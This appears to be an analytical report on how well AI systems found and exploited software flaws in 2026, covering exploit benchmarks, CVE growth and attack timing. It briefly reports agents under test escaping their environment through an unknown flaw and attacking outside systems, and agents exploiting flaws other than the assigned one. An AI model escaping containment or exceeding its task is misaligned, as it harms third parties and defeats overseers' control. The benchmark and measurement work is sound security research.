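Within each issuer, AI-found flaws are no more likely than others to allow remote code execution. They look more dangerous overall because people used AI mostly on server software. Google similarly says its own result largely reflects researchers' decisions to aim agents at critical infrastructure. These results don't show that an AI system would find worse flaws than a person searching the same program.

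Google's severity ratings, which use its own scale instead of CVSS, also show a smaller difference than the headline suggests. Google rated 58 per cent of probable AI-found flaws medium and 39 per cent low, compared with 28 and 69 per cent of other flaws. If every flaw had a rating, only about 3 per cent of each group was rated above medium.

Stenberg's observation concerns one project and has no comparison group. curl's other vulnerabilities might be mostly low and medium too.

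Severity ratings also depend on who assigns them. Garrity found that, among the findings in Anthropic's ledger rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. The outside firms had also lowered many of Claude's ratings, so the gap can't be due only to maintainers playing down flaws in their own software. Anthropic doesn't publish the CVSS metrics behind the ratings, so readers can't tell whether Claude overestimated an attacker's access or the likely damage, or used a different standard.

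The maintainers' 51.3 per cent is close to the share for CVE records in general, which Lbath and colleagues put at 46 per cent in 2025 and 56 per cent between July and October 2026. But Anthropic prioritises high and critical findings when reporting, so those not yet reported are probably less severe. Even by the model's generous ratings, only 27 per cent of the 23,019 findings in May were high or critical. The share was similar at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and Glasswing partner, where 400 of the 2,000 bugs it found in its own systems (20 per cent) were high or critical.

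## Can AI systems exploit the flaws they find?

AI agents can now build working exploits for some of the flaws they find. A working exploit is much stronger evidence of what an attacker could do with a flaw than a severity rating, which is an estimate. For most memory errors, the agents can only cause a crash, and standard defences stop many of the exploits they do build. But the best models improved so quickly during 2026 that results from the spring were out of date by the autumn.

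### How many known flaws can agents exploit?

ExploitGym, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, tests the ability to exploit vulnerabilities separately from the ability to find them. Its 898 tasks use real vulnerabilities that already have fixes. Of these tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs and libraries such as OpenSSL, 185 involve V8 (the JavaScript engine in Chrome) and 193 involve the Linux kernel.

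For each task, the agent gets the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must then attack a separate copy of the program and retrieve a secret that it can read only by running unauthorised code. Another AI system checks the record of the attempt to judge whether the agent used the flaw it was given.

Each agent had one attempt of up to two hours per task, with defences such as address randomisation (ASLR) and sandboxes turned off. Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws (17 per cent) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13 per cent). GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, exploited 54, and no other model exploited more than 15. Wang and colleagues then reran the successful tasks with standard defences turned on.

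| Target | Mythos Preview, defences off | Mythos Preview, defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

Mythos Preview lost about seven in ten of its successes, and GPT-5.5 lost more than eight in ten. Mythos Preview kept almost half of its V8 exploits, while GPT-5.5 did better against the Linux kernel. The totals of 45 and 21 may be slightly too low, because the researchers didn't rerun failed tasks, and a second attempt sometimes succeeds.

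The developers had switched off their safeguards for these tests, so the results show what the models can do without the restrictions ordinary customers face. With OpenAI's usual filters on and the standard instructions, GPT-5.5 built no exploits. In 88 per cent of those attempts, the filters blocked the agent before it used any tools.

### What the success rates leave out

Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, and nobody knows how many. Wang and colleagues lack reference exploits for some tasks, and many of the flaws came from fuzzers, which report crashes whether or not an attacker could use them. At least 239 of the flaws are exploitable with defences off, because agents exploited that many across all the experiments. Mythos Preview's success rate on exploitable flaws was therefore between 17 per cent (157 of 898) and 66 per cent (157 of 239).

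The two-hour limit also lowered the scores. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36 per cent of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 24 per cent. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours, it kept succeeding on more tasks well after the second hour. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, reached about 15 successes within the first 30 minutes and gained almost none after that.

In many runs, the agent retrieved the secret through a different flaw from the one in the task. This happened 69 times with Mythos Preview and 90 times with GPT-5.5. Usually the agent had come across a more useful flaw near the original. Less often, it concluded that the original was unexploitable and searched the program for another flaw, sometimes with a fuzzer.

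Wang and colleagues don't count these runs as successes because they want to measure whether an agent can exploit a particular flaw, though an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. Counting every retrieved secret raises the totals to 226 for Mythos Preview and 210 for GPT-5.5, which nearly closes the gap. But the tasks use old versions of software, and an agent may already know about other flaws in those versions, so these runs don't all involve new discoveries.

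### A crash that appeared only in a debug build

One of the V8 tasks began with a bug that looked harmless. Google's automated fuzzing service had reported it in October 2025, with five lines of JavaScript that crashed V8. The crash happened only in a debug build, which includes extra checks for programmers, because the code failed one of those checks, called an assertion. In the release build, the same lines produced an ordinary error message and did not damage memory.

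GPT-5.4 confirmed that the input was harmless in the release build. It then found that the mistake behind the crash went beyond the case in the five lines, because V8 could treat other kinds of object as text. It wrote a different input that made the release build read memory it shouldn't. The agent built on this step by step until it could run code of its choice.

All of this happened with ASLR and the sandboxes off. When the researchers turned them back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer run its code. The case is a good reason to investigate a failed assertion before dismissing it as a problem with the test build, but it doesn't show an AI system taking over a browser that people use.

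### Where agents get stuck

ExploitBench, the V8 benchmark with the five stages described earlier, records how far an agent gets even when it doesn't fully succeed. Lee and Brumley gave each agent a description of the flaw and its fix, but no input that triggers the flaw, and left V8's normal defences on. Each agent had three runs per flaw, of up to 300 steps each. The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model reached each stage in at least one run.

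| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggering the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Limited access to memory | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Access beyond V8's sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Running code of the agent's choice | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The models publicly available in May could often trigger a flaw, and some could read or write memory inside V8's sandbox, but they almost never escaped it. The exception was GPT-5.5, which used one flaw to run its own code when it worked through OpenAI's Codex software instead of the benchmark's standard set-up. Most of Mythos Preview's failures also came at the sandbox, but once it escaped, it usually took control.

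*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Mythos Preview's exploits that was more reliable than the publicly known ones for the same flaw. Lee had discussed the same approach with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex. However, success in this benchmark means taking over one browser tab, and an attacker would need another flaw to reach the rest of the computer.

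Mythos Preview exploited 18 of 41 V8 flaws in ExploitBench (44 per cent) but 17 of 185 in ExploitGym with the defences on (9 per cent). The choice of flaws probably explains much of the difference. ExploitBench took its flaws from a tracker of V8 exploits, whereas ExploitGym included many found by fuzzers, and agents did worse on those than on flaws reported by people. Agents in ExploitBench also saw the fix and had three attempts. Neither percentage is therefore an estimate of the share of all V8 bugs that AI can exploit.

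Attackers often have only the compiled program, which lacks the names, comments and structure that make source code readable. *CyberBinGym* tests agents under this condition. It supplies 100 pairs of compiled programs, each with one version from before a fix and one from after, and no description of the flaw. The agent has to work out what changed, trigger the flaw and then exploit the older version.

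| Agent | Flaws triggered, out of 100 | Flaws exploited, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 6 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 |

A model's record at finding bugs is a poor guide to how well it can exploit them. Codex and Claude were almost equally good at triggering flaws, yet Codex exploited more than three times as many. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 is better than earlier Opus models at identifying vulnerabilities but "substantially behind" Mythos 5, a model with more specialised access, at exploiting them.

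The researchers tested how much seeing the fix helped by giving Codex 20 of the tasks both with and without the patched program. With it, Codex triggered 18 of the flaws instead of 11, and exploited five instead of two. The second increase is small enough that it could be partly luck. But records from the main test also suggest that the fix helped. In 17 of the 26 successful runs, the change between versions pointed to the flaw that the agent went on to exploit.

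In four other runs, Codex found the flaw that the patch had fixed, judged it too weak and looked for a better one. So not all of the 20 exploits in the main test use the patched flaw.

The researchers also rebuilt the 20 programs that Codex had exploited, adding standard defences. Codex still triggered 15 of the flaws but exploited only two. The defences may not have stopped all 18 other attempts, because results vary between runs and some exploits failed to reach the target properly. In a separate test of 20 tasks, a single attempt succeeded about 12 per cent of the time, and at least one of three attempts succeeded on 25 per cent of the tasks.

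The gap between triggering a flaw and exploiting it can be much smaller for flaws that don't involve memory. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Each model had to find a flaw in each contract and use it to steal the money in a simulation. With eight attempts per contract, Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, taking a simulated $35 million. All 12 contracts had already suffered real attacks, so all were exploitable, which is not true of every bug in an ordinary collection of reports.

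### From 2 Firefox exploits to 181

The clearest comparison between generations of models uses bugs that an AI system found. After Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox for bugs in early 2026, Ben Asher and colleagues asked it to exploit the flaws they had reported to Mozilla. To succeed, it had to read and write a file on the target system. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total.

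A month later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). The model produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in another 29 attempts. Both experiments used a test version of Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox, so none of these exploits alone would have taken over a normal copy of Firefox.

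Many of the 181 exploits used the same flaws. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a test of 250 runs, five from each of 50 groups of crashes. The model could examine all the crashes and choose which to develop into exploits. Almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those, Mythos Preview found others it could use, bringing its total to four distinct bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

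The jump from 2 to 181 therefore mostly measures how reliably a model can exploit the few bugs best suited to it. It doesn't mean that the share of Firefox bugs that AI can exploit grew ninetyfold. The increase still matters a lot, since an attacker needs only one working exploit.

Carlini and colleagues also tested models on about 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst crash that a model could cause. Opus 4.6 never gained full control over what a program would run next. Mythos Preview did so on 10 targets, but it also produced 595 crashes in the two least serious grades.

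The research group Epoch AI points out that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both scored close to the maximum on several older cybersecurity tests, which made it hard to see how much better Mythos Preview was at building exploits. ExploitGym and ExploitBench were difficult enough to show the difference, at least in May.

By September, ExploitBench had also become too easy. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the new model scored 100 per cent, compared with 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous best. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4 per cent, compared with 30.4 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and 30.3 per cent for Sol. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from May, because OpenAI ran its models without a time limit. OpenAI doesn't give a separate ExploitGym result with the defences on.

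A model may do well on old flaws because its training data included write-ups of them. Carlini and colleagues noticed Mythos Preview referring to published instructions when it worked on some known Linux flaws. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra exploited them in 39 per cent of attempts, still far ahead of Sol, which did so in 5.5 per cent, or 11.5 per cent with looser limits. Astra's score was lower than on the older set, which could mean that familiarity had helped it there, that the new flaws were harder, or both.

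Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are also catching up. Lbath and colleagues found that they followed within months of the first systems that could find and validate flaws on their own. One open-weight model, GLM 5.3, succeeded in 12 per cent of 410 attempts on a browser benchmark, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. In May, an earlier version, GLM 5.1, had failed to use any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench to run its own code.

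Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. GLM's result suggests that they were about right for at least one kind of target. Wide availability also limits what developers' safeguards can achieve, because people who run a model on their own computers don't have to use the developer's filters.

### A lasting filter or a closing lag?

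Most of the bugs that AI finds will never be much use to attackers, however many it finds, if exploiting them remains much harder than finding them. But if AI's ability to exploit bugs is only developing later than its ability to find them, better models will turn many of today's harmless-looking crashes into exploits.

The best evidence that AI systems will keep finding flaws they can't fully exploit is that some flaws give an attacker very little control. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system that lets a stranger crash a machine remotely, which is serious but doesn't give them control of it. It also found a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a video-processing library, that lets an attacker write only a few bytes outside a buffer. Carlini and colleagues expect this bug to be hard to exploit. Even a more capable model would need to combine such a flaw with another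 to gain more control.

Defences also prevented most of the successes in both ExploitGym and CyberBinGym. The newest models still sometimes fail on difficult targets. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware with no planted flaws, Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the most difficult category.

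However, many flaws that earlier models failed to exploit turned out to be exploitable. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench means that it could exploit all 41 flaws, including the 23 that Mythos Preview had failed to exploit in the main test four months earlier. If Astra's ExploitGym score covers all 898 tasks, it amounts to about 381 successes, far more than the 239 flaws that all the agents in the original study had exploited between them.

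Defences do not always prevent exploitation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests by experts in which the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a complete attack. When the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Lbath and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment and attacked several outside systems.

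The lag explanation therefore fits flaws that a skilled person could already exploit, such as those in ExploitBench. It fits an ordinary collection of crashes less well, because nobody knows how many of them are exploitable. The rise in ExploitGym scores shows that the exploitable share is larger than the May results suggested, but it doesn't show how many of the additional exploits would work against standard defences.

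Even if the share of flaws that agents can exploit stayed the same, they could build more exploits as the number of unfixed flaws grew. For example, if agents can exploit 5 per cent of the unfixed flaws in a program with its defences on, they could build 50 exploits from 1,000 flaws and 250 from 5,000. Judging the danger therefore requires knowing both the share that agents can exploit and the number of flaws that remain unfixed.

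### Using exploits to decide what to fix first

Maintainers can also use AI's ability to build exploits to sort their bug reports. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits, to save time, but an agent makes the attempt much cheaper. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task in ExploitGym, and Codex cost about $28 per task in CyberBinGym. Including failed attempts, each working exploit cost roughly $260 with GPT-5.5 and $140 with Codex. Harder targets cost more, with Mythos Preview averaging $204 per run on ExploitBench.

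The Firefox experiment partly tested this kind of sorting. Mythos Preview had to choose which of 50 groups of crashes were worth developing into exploits, and it chose the same two bugs almost every time. A maintainer with 50 similar reports would want to fix those two first. A model can also identify promising bugs without being able to exploit them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to have recognised the same two bugs as promising but failed to exploit them, and it did better when Anthropic removed them and it had to try others.

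A maintainer who has 200 reports and gets working exploits for 20 of them can fix those 20 first, but can't safely close the other 180, because a better model may later produce exploits for them. AI developers' safeguards can also prevent maintainers from getting exploits. At its launch, Astra refused to create even a proof-of-concept exploit for most users, and OpenAI planned to give defenders more access through a separate programme.

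An exploit may also use a different bug from the one reported. In ExploitGym, 90 of the 210 secrets that GPT-5.5 retrieved came through a flaw other than the one in the task. A maintainer who took such an exploit as proof that the reported bug was exploitable would prioritize the wrong fix and leave the more dangerous flaw in place. One way to check is to fix the reported bug and run the exploit again. If it still works, it uses a different bug, which also needs to be found.

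## Have attacks risen along with reported vulnerabilities?

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 reported vulnerabilities (CVE records) from January to October 2026, more than double the 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The share with a High or Critical severity score also rose, from 46 per cent in 2025 to 56 per cent between July and October 2026. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used grew more slowly, by between 10 and 70 per cent, depending on who counted and over what period.

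The number of new CVE records per month rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October, faster than forecasters expected. In June, FIRST, the association of security response teams, expected about 66,000 records for the whole year, according to *Security Stagflation* (Atkinson). By mid-November the total was above 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

### Where the extra records came from

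More CVE records don't mean that software has become worse, because many of the newly reported flaws are old. Where Lbath and colleagues could date the flawed code, people reported severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often from July to October 2026 as in 2025. (They could date most Linux kernel records but only 2 to 3 per cent of the others.)

Two thirds of the increase came from six of the organisations that issue CVE records: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel team, Chrome and Microsoft. Issuers count bugs differently. The kernel team assigns a CVE number to almost any fix that might affect security, while Mozilla has put more than a hundred bugs under one number. The same amount of bug-finding can therefore add very different numbers of CVE records.

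Some of the increase also reflects changes in reporting. According to FIRST figures cited by Atkinson, the security chief of the non-profit Center for Internet Security, the volume of GitHub's security advisories rose 449 per cent in a year, to about five and a half times its earlier level, and VulnCheck's activity as an issuer of CVE numbers rose 3,119 per cent, or about 32-fold. VulnCheck issues numbers for flaws that no other issuer covers, and it was working through a backlog of flaws that had never had one. Getting a CVE number made those flaws no more dangerous, except that more people then knew about them.

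Changes in reporting can't explain the whole increase, though. It affected every type of vulnerability and about two thirds of the largest issuers. Lbath and colleagues also found that software makers issued 2.8 times as many records about their own products as a year earlier. Between 2019 and 2025, that number had never grown by more than a factor of 1.3 in a year. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, grew only by a factor of 1.6. Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that the owners of code have gained the most from AI bug-finding so far. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if companies had decided to publish more of their own findings.

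The rise in severity is harder to attribute to changes in reporting, because it remains when Lbath and colleagues compare only the same issuers or only the same types of vulnerability.

### Why so few records name an AI finder

An AI system is named as the finder in 2,290 CVE records from the first ten months of 2026, up from 268 in 2025. Such records still made up only 2.4 to 2.8 per cent of each quarter's total.

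Lbath and colleagues treat the share of vulnerabilities credited to AI, less than 3 per cent, as a lower bound on the share AI found. About 57 per cent of the year's records name no finder, and the rest usually credit a person or a company without mentioning the tools they used. Someone who finds a flaw with Claude, for example, can be recorded as its only finder.

The finders' names provide some indirect evidence of AI's role. The records credited 2.6 times as many different finders as a year earlier, and 70 per cent of the credits went to people or organisations that had never been credited before. That share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, when it was 51 per cent. AI would probably bring in many newcomers if it made bug-finding easier, but the backlog of unnumbered flaws could also have brought in new names. AI's true share could be anywhere from about 3 per cent to most of the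 total.

### How people track and predict attacks

A CVE record doesn't show whether anyone has exploited the flaw it describes. Security teams get that information from catalogues of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), and they use a scoring system called EPSS to judge which flaws attackers are likely to exploit next.

The US agency CISA adds a vulnerability to its KEV catalogue once it has reliable evidence of an attack. VulnCheck's catalogue is larger because it draws on more reports. In the first half of 2026, 79 sources were each the first to report an attack on at least one flaw, according to Garrity. VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded attacks on 61 of the flaws newly listed in that period, and CISA had listed only 12 of the 61. A flaw's absence from CISA's catalogue is therefore weak evidence that nobody is attacking it.

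VulnCheck's catalogue has gaps too, because it can include only attacks that somebody notices and reports. It covers some products much better than others. Content management systems, the software behind many websites, accounted for a third of its new entries, and many of those were for flaws in WordPress plug-ins. Patchstack and Wordfence, two firms that assign identification numbers to such flaws, were the first to report attacks on 90 of the 495 flaws. Software that is watched less closely may be attacked just as often but have fewer entries.

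EPSS, a statistical model run by FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers somewhere will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. It is trained on recorded attacks, so its estimates can reflect gaps in those records. They also don't take into account any particular owner's installation.

EPSS scores are often very different from CVSS severity scores. Cisco's security research group, Talos (2026), found about 3,700 vulnerabilities with a CVSS score of 9 or more, and 95 per cent of them had an EPSS score below 5 per cent. Only 32 had an EPSS score of 50 per cent or more, and CISA had already listed 25 of those as exploited. An owner who rushed to fix everything with a CVSS score of 9 or more would spend most of that effort on flaws that attackers were unlikely to use that month.

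Talos describes the odds of exploitation for the low-scoring flaws as “tiny”, but small probabilities add up. If 3,500 flaws each have a 1 per cent chance of exploitation in the next month, attackers will probably use about 35 of them. The risk from a single flaw also accumulates if the owner never fixes it. With a constant 5 per cent chance each month, the chance of exploitation within a year would be:

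```
1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46, or 46 per cent
```

Talos compared EPSS scores with CISA's list at one point in time, so some of the 25 flaws may have received their high scores only after the attacks began. The overlap therefore doesn't show that EPSS predicts attacks well.

FIRST has used both tools to estimate how much of the 2026 increase matters to security teams. Atkinson reports that only about 7 per cent of the year's vulnerabilities were in a KEV catalogue or had an EPSS score above 10 per cent, and that the number needing urgent attention had barely changed by June.

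### How much has exploitation grown?

VulnCheck newly listed 495 vulnerabilities as exploited in the first half of 2026. That was 10 per cent more than in the previous six months, while the number of CVE records grew by 45 per cent. Talos found 13 per cent more exploited vulnerabilities and 49 per cent more CVE records in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025.

Other counts show faster growth. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) reports that exploited vulnerabilities rose from 161 in the first half of 2025 to 215 in the same period of 2026. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) found that CISA had added 324 flaws to its catalogue by 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025.

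Figures from Google Threat Intelligence Group show the fastest growth. It counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) describes this as growth of almost 100 per cent, but the article's monthly averages, 10.5 in 2025 and 18 in 2026, give an increase of about 70 per cent.

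| Who counted | Periods compared | Exploited vulnerabilities | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrity, for VulnCheck | Second half of 2025, first half of 2026 | About 450, then 495 | 10% |
| Cisco Talos | First halves of 2025 and 2026 | Not stated | 13% |
| Recorded Future | First halves of 2025 and 2026 | 161, then 215 | 34% |
| KBY Technologies, from CISA's catalogue | 2025, and 2026 to 27 November | 224, then 324 | 45% |
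| Google Threat Intelligence Group | All of 2025, January to August 2026 | 10.5 a month, then 18 | About 70% |

Several differences between the counts help explain the range. VulnCheck lists flaws of any age, so steady attacks on old software make its total less sensitive to a surge in new flaws. Greig describes Google's 141 as vulnerabilities both disclosed and exploited during the eight months, which would leave out attacks on older flaws. Google's count is also much smaller than VulnCheck's, which grows by more than 80 flaws a month. Many of those are in WordPress plug-ins that a count focused on major intrusions might omit.

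The figures also cover different periods. VulnCheck's stop in June, whereas Google's include July and August, when disclosures exceeded 10,000 a month. CISA's catalogue suggests that exploitation picked up in the second half of the year. If Talos and KBY counted the same entries in the same way, the catalogue grew by 13 per cent in the first half and by 45 per cent over the year to late November, so growth after June must have been well above 45 per cent.

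These figures are all below the 126 per cent growth in CVE records. Exploitation has therefore risen, but by a smaller percentage than disclosure.

### Do attackers use AI-found flaws more often?

Garrity also found that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 per cent, of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that public lists credited AI with finding. The 14 included flaws in Microsoft Windows, the Linux kernel and BeyondTrust's remote-access software. With so few cases the true rate is uncertain, and a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.2 per cent.

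VulnCheck's overall figure for the same six months was 1.4 per cent. Garrity found no evidence in the data that AI-found flaws are more likely to be exploited than others. But the two percentages measure different things. The 1.3 per cent is the share of a fixed group of flaws that attackers have used. The 1.4 per cent is the number of flaws newly listed as exploited, including old ones, divided by the number of CVE records published in the same period.

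VulnCheck's figures allow a rough like-for-like comparison. The 1.4 per cent implies about 35,000 new CVE records in the first half of 2026. Of the 495 newly exploited flaws, 148 had been public for more than a year, so at most 347 could have been among those 35,000. This means that at most about 1 per cent of the new vulnerabilities were known to be exploited by the end of June. AI-found flaws might therefore be exploited somewhat more often than average, although the confidence interval includes no difference.

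A higher rate wouldn't necessarily mean that AI finds flaws that are more useful to attackers, because people have aimed AI tools at important software, which attackers prefer too. Attackers also had little time to exploit the AI-found flaws. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) points out that Anthropic's Project Glasswing began only in April, and similar programmes from Microsoft and OpenAI in May.

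A later count by VulnCheck covers only flaws found by Anthropic. As of 9 November, it included 442 CVE records, and attackers had used two of the flaws, or 0.45 per cent. The 95 per cent interval is about 0.1 to 1.6 per cent, so this rate is statistically compatible with the earlier 1.3 per cent. Many of the 442 flaws were also only weeks or months old.

### A constant share of a growing total

A finding that AI-found flaws are no more likely to be exploited than others is easy to misread as a finding that they add no danger. The headline of CyberScoop's article on the VulnCheck report, for example, adds that “the threat level has not changed”. But the number of exploited vulnerabilities depends on the number published as well as on the share that attackers use:

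```
40,000 published × 1.4% exploited =   560
80,000 published × 1.4% exploited = 1,120
80,000 published × 0.7% exploited =   560
```

If the share of published vulnerabilities that are exploited stays at 1.4 per cent while the number published doubles, the number exploited doubles too. The number exploited stays the same only if the share halves.

VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVE records fell in the first half of 2026, but not by enough to offset the growth in CVE records. The ratio had peaked at 2.7 per cent in the second half of 2023. VulnCheck's growth figures imply that it fell by about a quarter, from about 1.85 per cent in the second half of 2025 to 1.4 per cent in the first half of 2026. With 45 per cent more CVE records, the number of exploited vulnerabilities still rose by 10 per cent.

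There are good reasons to expect the share to keep falling. Recorded Future argues that attackers still have to choose flaws that offer wide reach, reliable results and a return on their effort, so only a small proportion of new discoveries is likely to be a threat. Of the 215 exploited vulnerabilities it studied, attackers could use 142 over a network without an account on the system. Most of the extra CVE records could describe flaws that attackers would ignore because they don't meet this standard.

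The share could also stop falling. An attacker who has time to build ten exploits a month will build ten whether there are 5,000 or 15,000 new flaws to choose from. If AI lets the same attacker build a hundred, the number of available flaws matters much more. The fall in the first half of the year happened before many attackers had access to models that were good at building exploits, so it isn't a reliable guide to 2027.

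### Are attacks coming sooner?

Garrity found that the median time between the publication of a CVE record and the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Lbath and colleagues, by contrast, found no noticeable change in the time to attack. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, reports that the mean time to exploit measured by Google's security firm Mandiant has dropped to minus seven days, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before a fix existed.

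These results differ largely because they measure different intervals for different groups of flaws.

| Source | Interval | Flaws included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrity | CVE publication to first evidence of an attack | All newly listed by VulnCheck, of any age | Median fell from 120 to 80 days |
| Lbath and colleagues | CVE publication to listing by CISA | Only those listed within 90 days | Median of 2 to 5 days every year since 2022 |
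| Recorded Future | Disclosure to reported or detected attack | 215 exploited in the first half of 2026, of any age | Median of 31 days, mean of 564 |
| Czarniak, citing Mandiant | Release of a fix to first observed attack | Flaws that Mandiant tracked | Mean of −7 days in 2025 |

VulnCheck's median fell partly because old flaws made up a smaller share of the list, not because attackers had become much faster at using new ones. According to Garrity's report, 38 per cent of the flaws listed in 2025 had evidence of an attack within 31 days of publication, compared with 39 per cent in the first half of 2026. The share that had been public for more than a year changed more, falling from 36 to 30 per cent.

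Rapid growth in disclosures can also lower the median by itself. Suppose attackers exploit 1 per cent of new flaws immediately and another 1 per cent a year later. With 10,000 new flaws every year, they exploit 100 new flaws and 100 year-old ones annually. If disclosures then double to 20,000, they exploit 200 new flaws that year and still 100 from the year before. The share exploited immediately rises from a half to two thirds, although the attackers haven't changed their behaviour.

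Lbath and colleagues largely avoid both problems by looking only at flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of publication, which makes the years comparable. The share of these flaws listed on or before the day of publication was between 24 and 30 per cent, with no trend, so the quick attacks have not become quicker. However, the method can't detect a change in attacks that take longer than 90 days. It also covers only CVE records published up to mid-July 2026, so it would have missed any large-scale use of AI by attackers that began in the autumn.

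Mandiant's mean is sensitive to a few extreme cases. If attackers use nine flaws three days after the fix and a tenth 97 days before it, the mean is minus seven days. The mean alone therefore doesn't show that attackers "often" strike a week before a fix exists, as Czarniak states. The mean had also already fallen from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software, so AI can't have caused most of the decline.

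More recently, the security firm Rapid7 found that 71 per cent of exploitation from July to September 2026 began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Recorded Future's figure for the first half of the year was 38 per cent. The two firms track different flaws, so the difference between their figures doesn't show that attacks accelerated over the summer, though they may have.

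### A zero-day exploit that Google judged AI-built

Most of the figures so far cover flaws regardless of who found them or how attackers used them. There is less direct evidence that criminals use AI to find or exploit flaws.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had for the first time found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. A zero-day is a vulnerability with no fix available yet. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication (the extra login step that often asks for a code from a phone) in a popular open-source, web-based tool for administering computers. The criminal group planned to use it against many targets at once.

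Google inferred from the exploit's code, with high confidence, that an AI model had helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it. The signs included textbook formatting and a severity score that the model had apparently made up (SiliconANGLE, 2026). SiliconANGLE calls this the first confirmed case, but Google's conclusion is a judgement from circumstantial evidence, since people can also write tidy code.

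The attack may never have succeeded. Google told the tool's makers about the flaw, and they released a fix. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says this work “may have prevented” the planned attack, and SiliconANGLE reports that the criminals' mistakes had probably interfered with the exploit anyway. The case shows that criminals have tried to use AI to find and exploit unknown flaws, but not that this is common.

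### Did the attacks use new flaws or old ones?

Most of the growth in Google's count came from N-days, which are vulnerabilities whose fix is public but not installed everywhere. Woollacott reports that zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 2.5 N-days a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026. Google suggests that attackers may find it easier to have AI study fixes, announcements and sample exploits than to have it search for unknown flaws.

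Some N-days began as AI discoveries. An agent from the company Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software without human help. Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of its disclosure in February, and five more groups within seven days. The attackers stole data and installed cryptocurrency-mining programs, among other things. They appear to have learned of the flaw from the disclosure, and it is unknown whether they would eventually have found it themselves.

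Newly published flaws can attract attacks even faster. On 8 November VulnCheck issued CVE numbers for a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a program that medical practices use for patient records. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attacks on five of them reached VulnCheck's decoy machines within 24 hours. VulnCheck set up the decoys to watch for such attacks, so it could detect them much sooner than an ordinary clinic might.

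Attackers also still exploit old vulnerabilities. Of the 215 exploited vulnerabilities Recorded Future counted, 53 dated from before 2025, including 17 from 2020 or earlier. One campaign used 13 vulnerabilities dating from 2016 to 2025. According to Talos, 46 per cent of the vulnerabilities under active attack in mid-2026 dated from 2025 or earlier.

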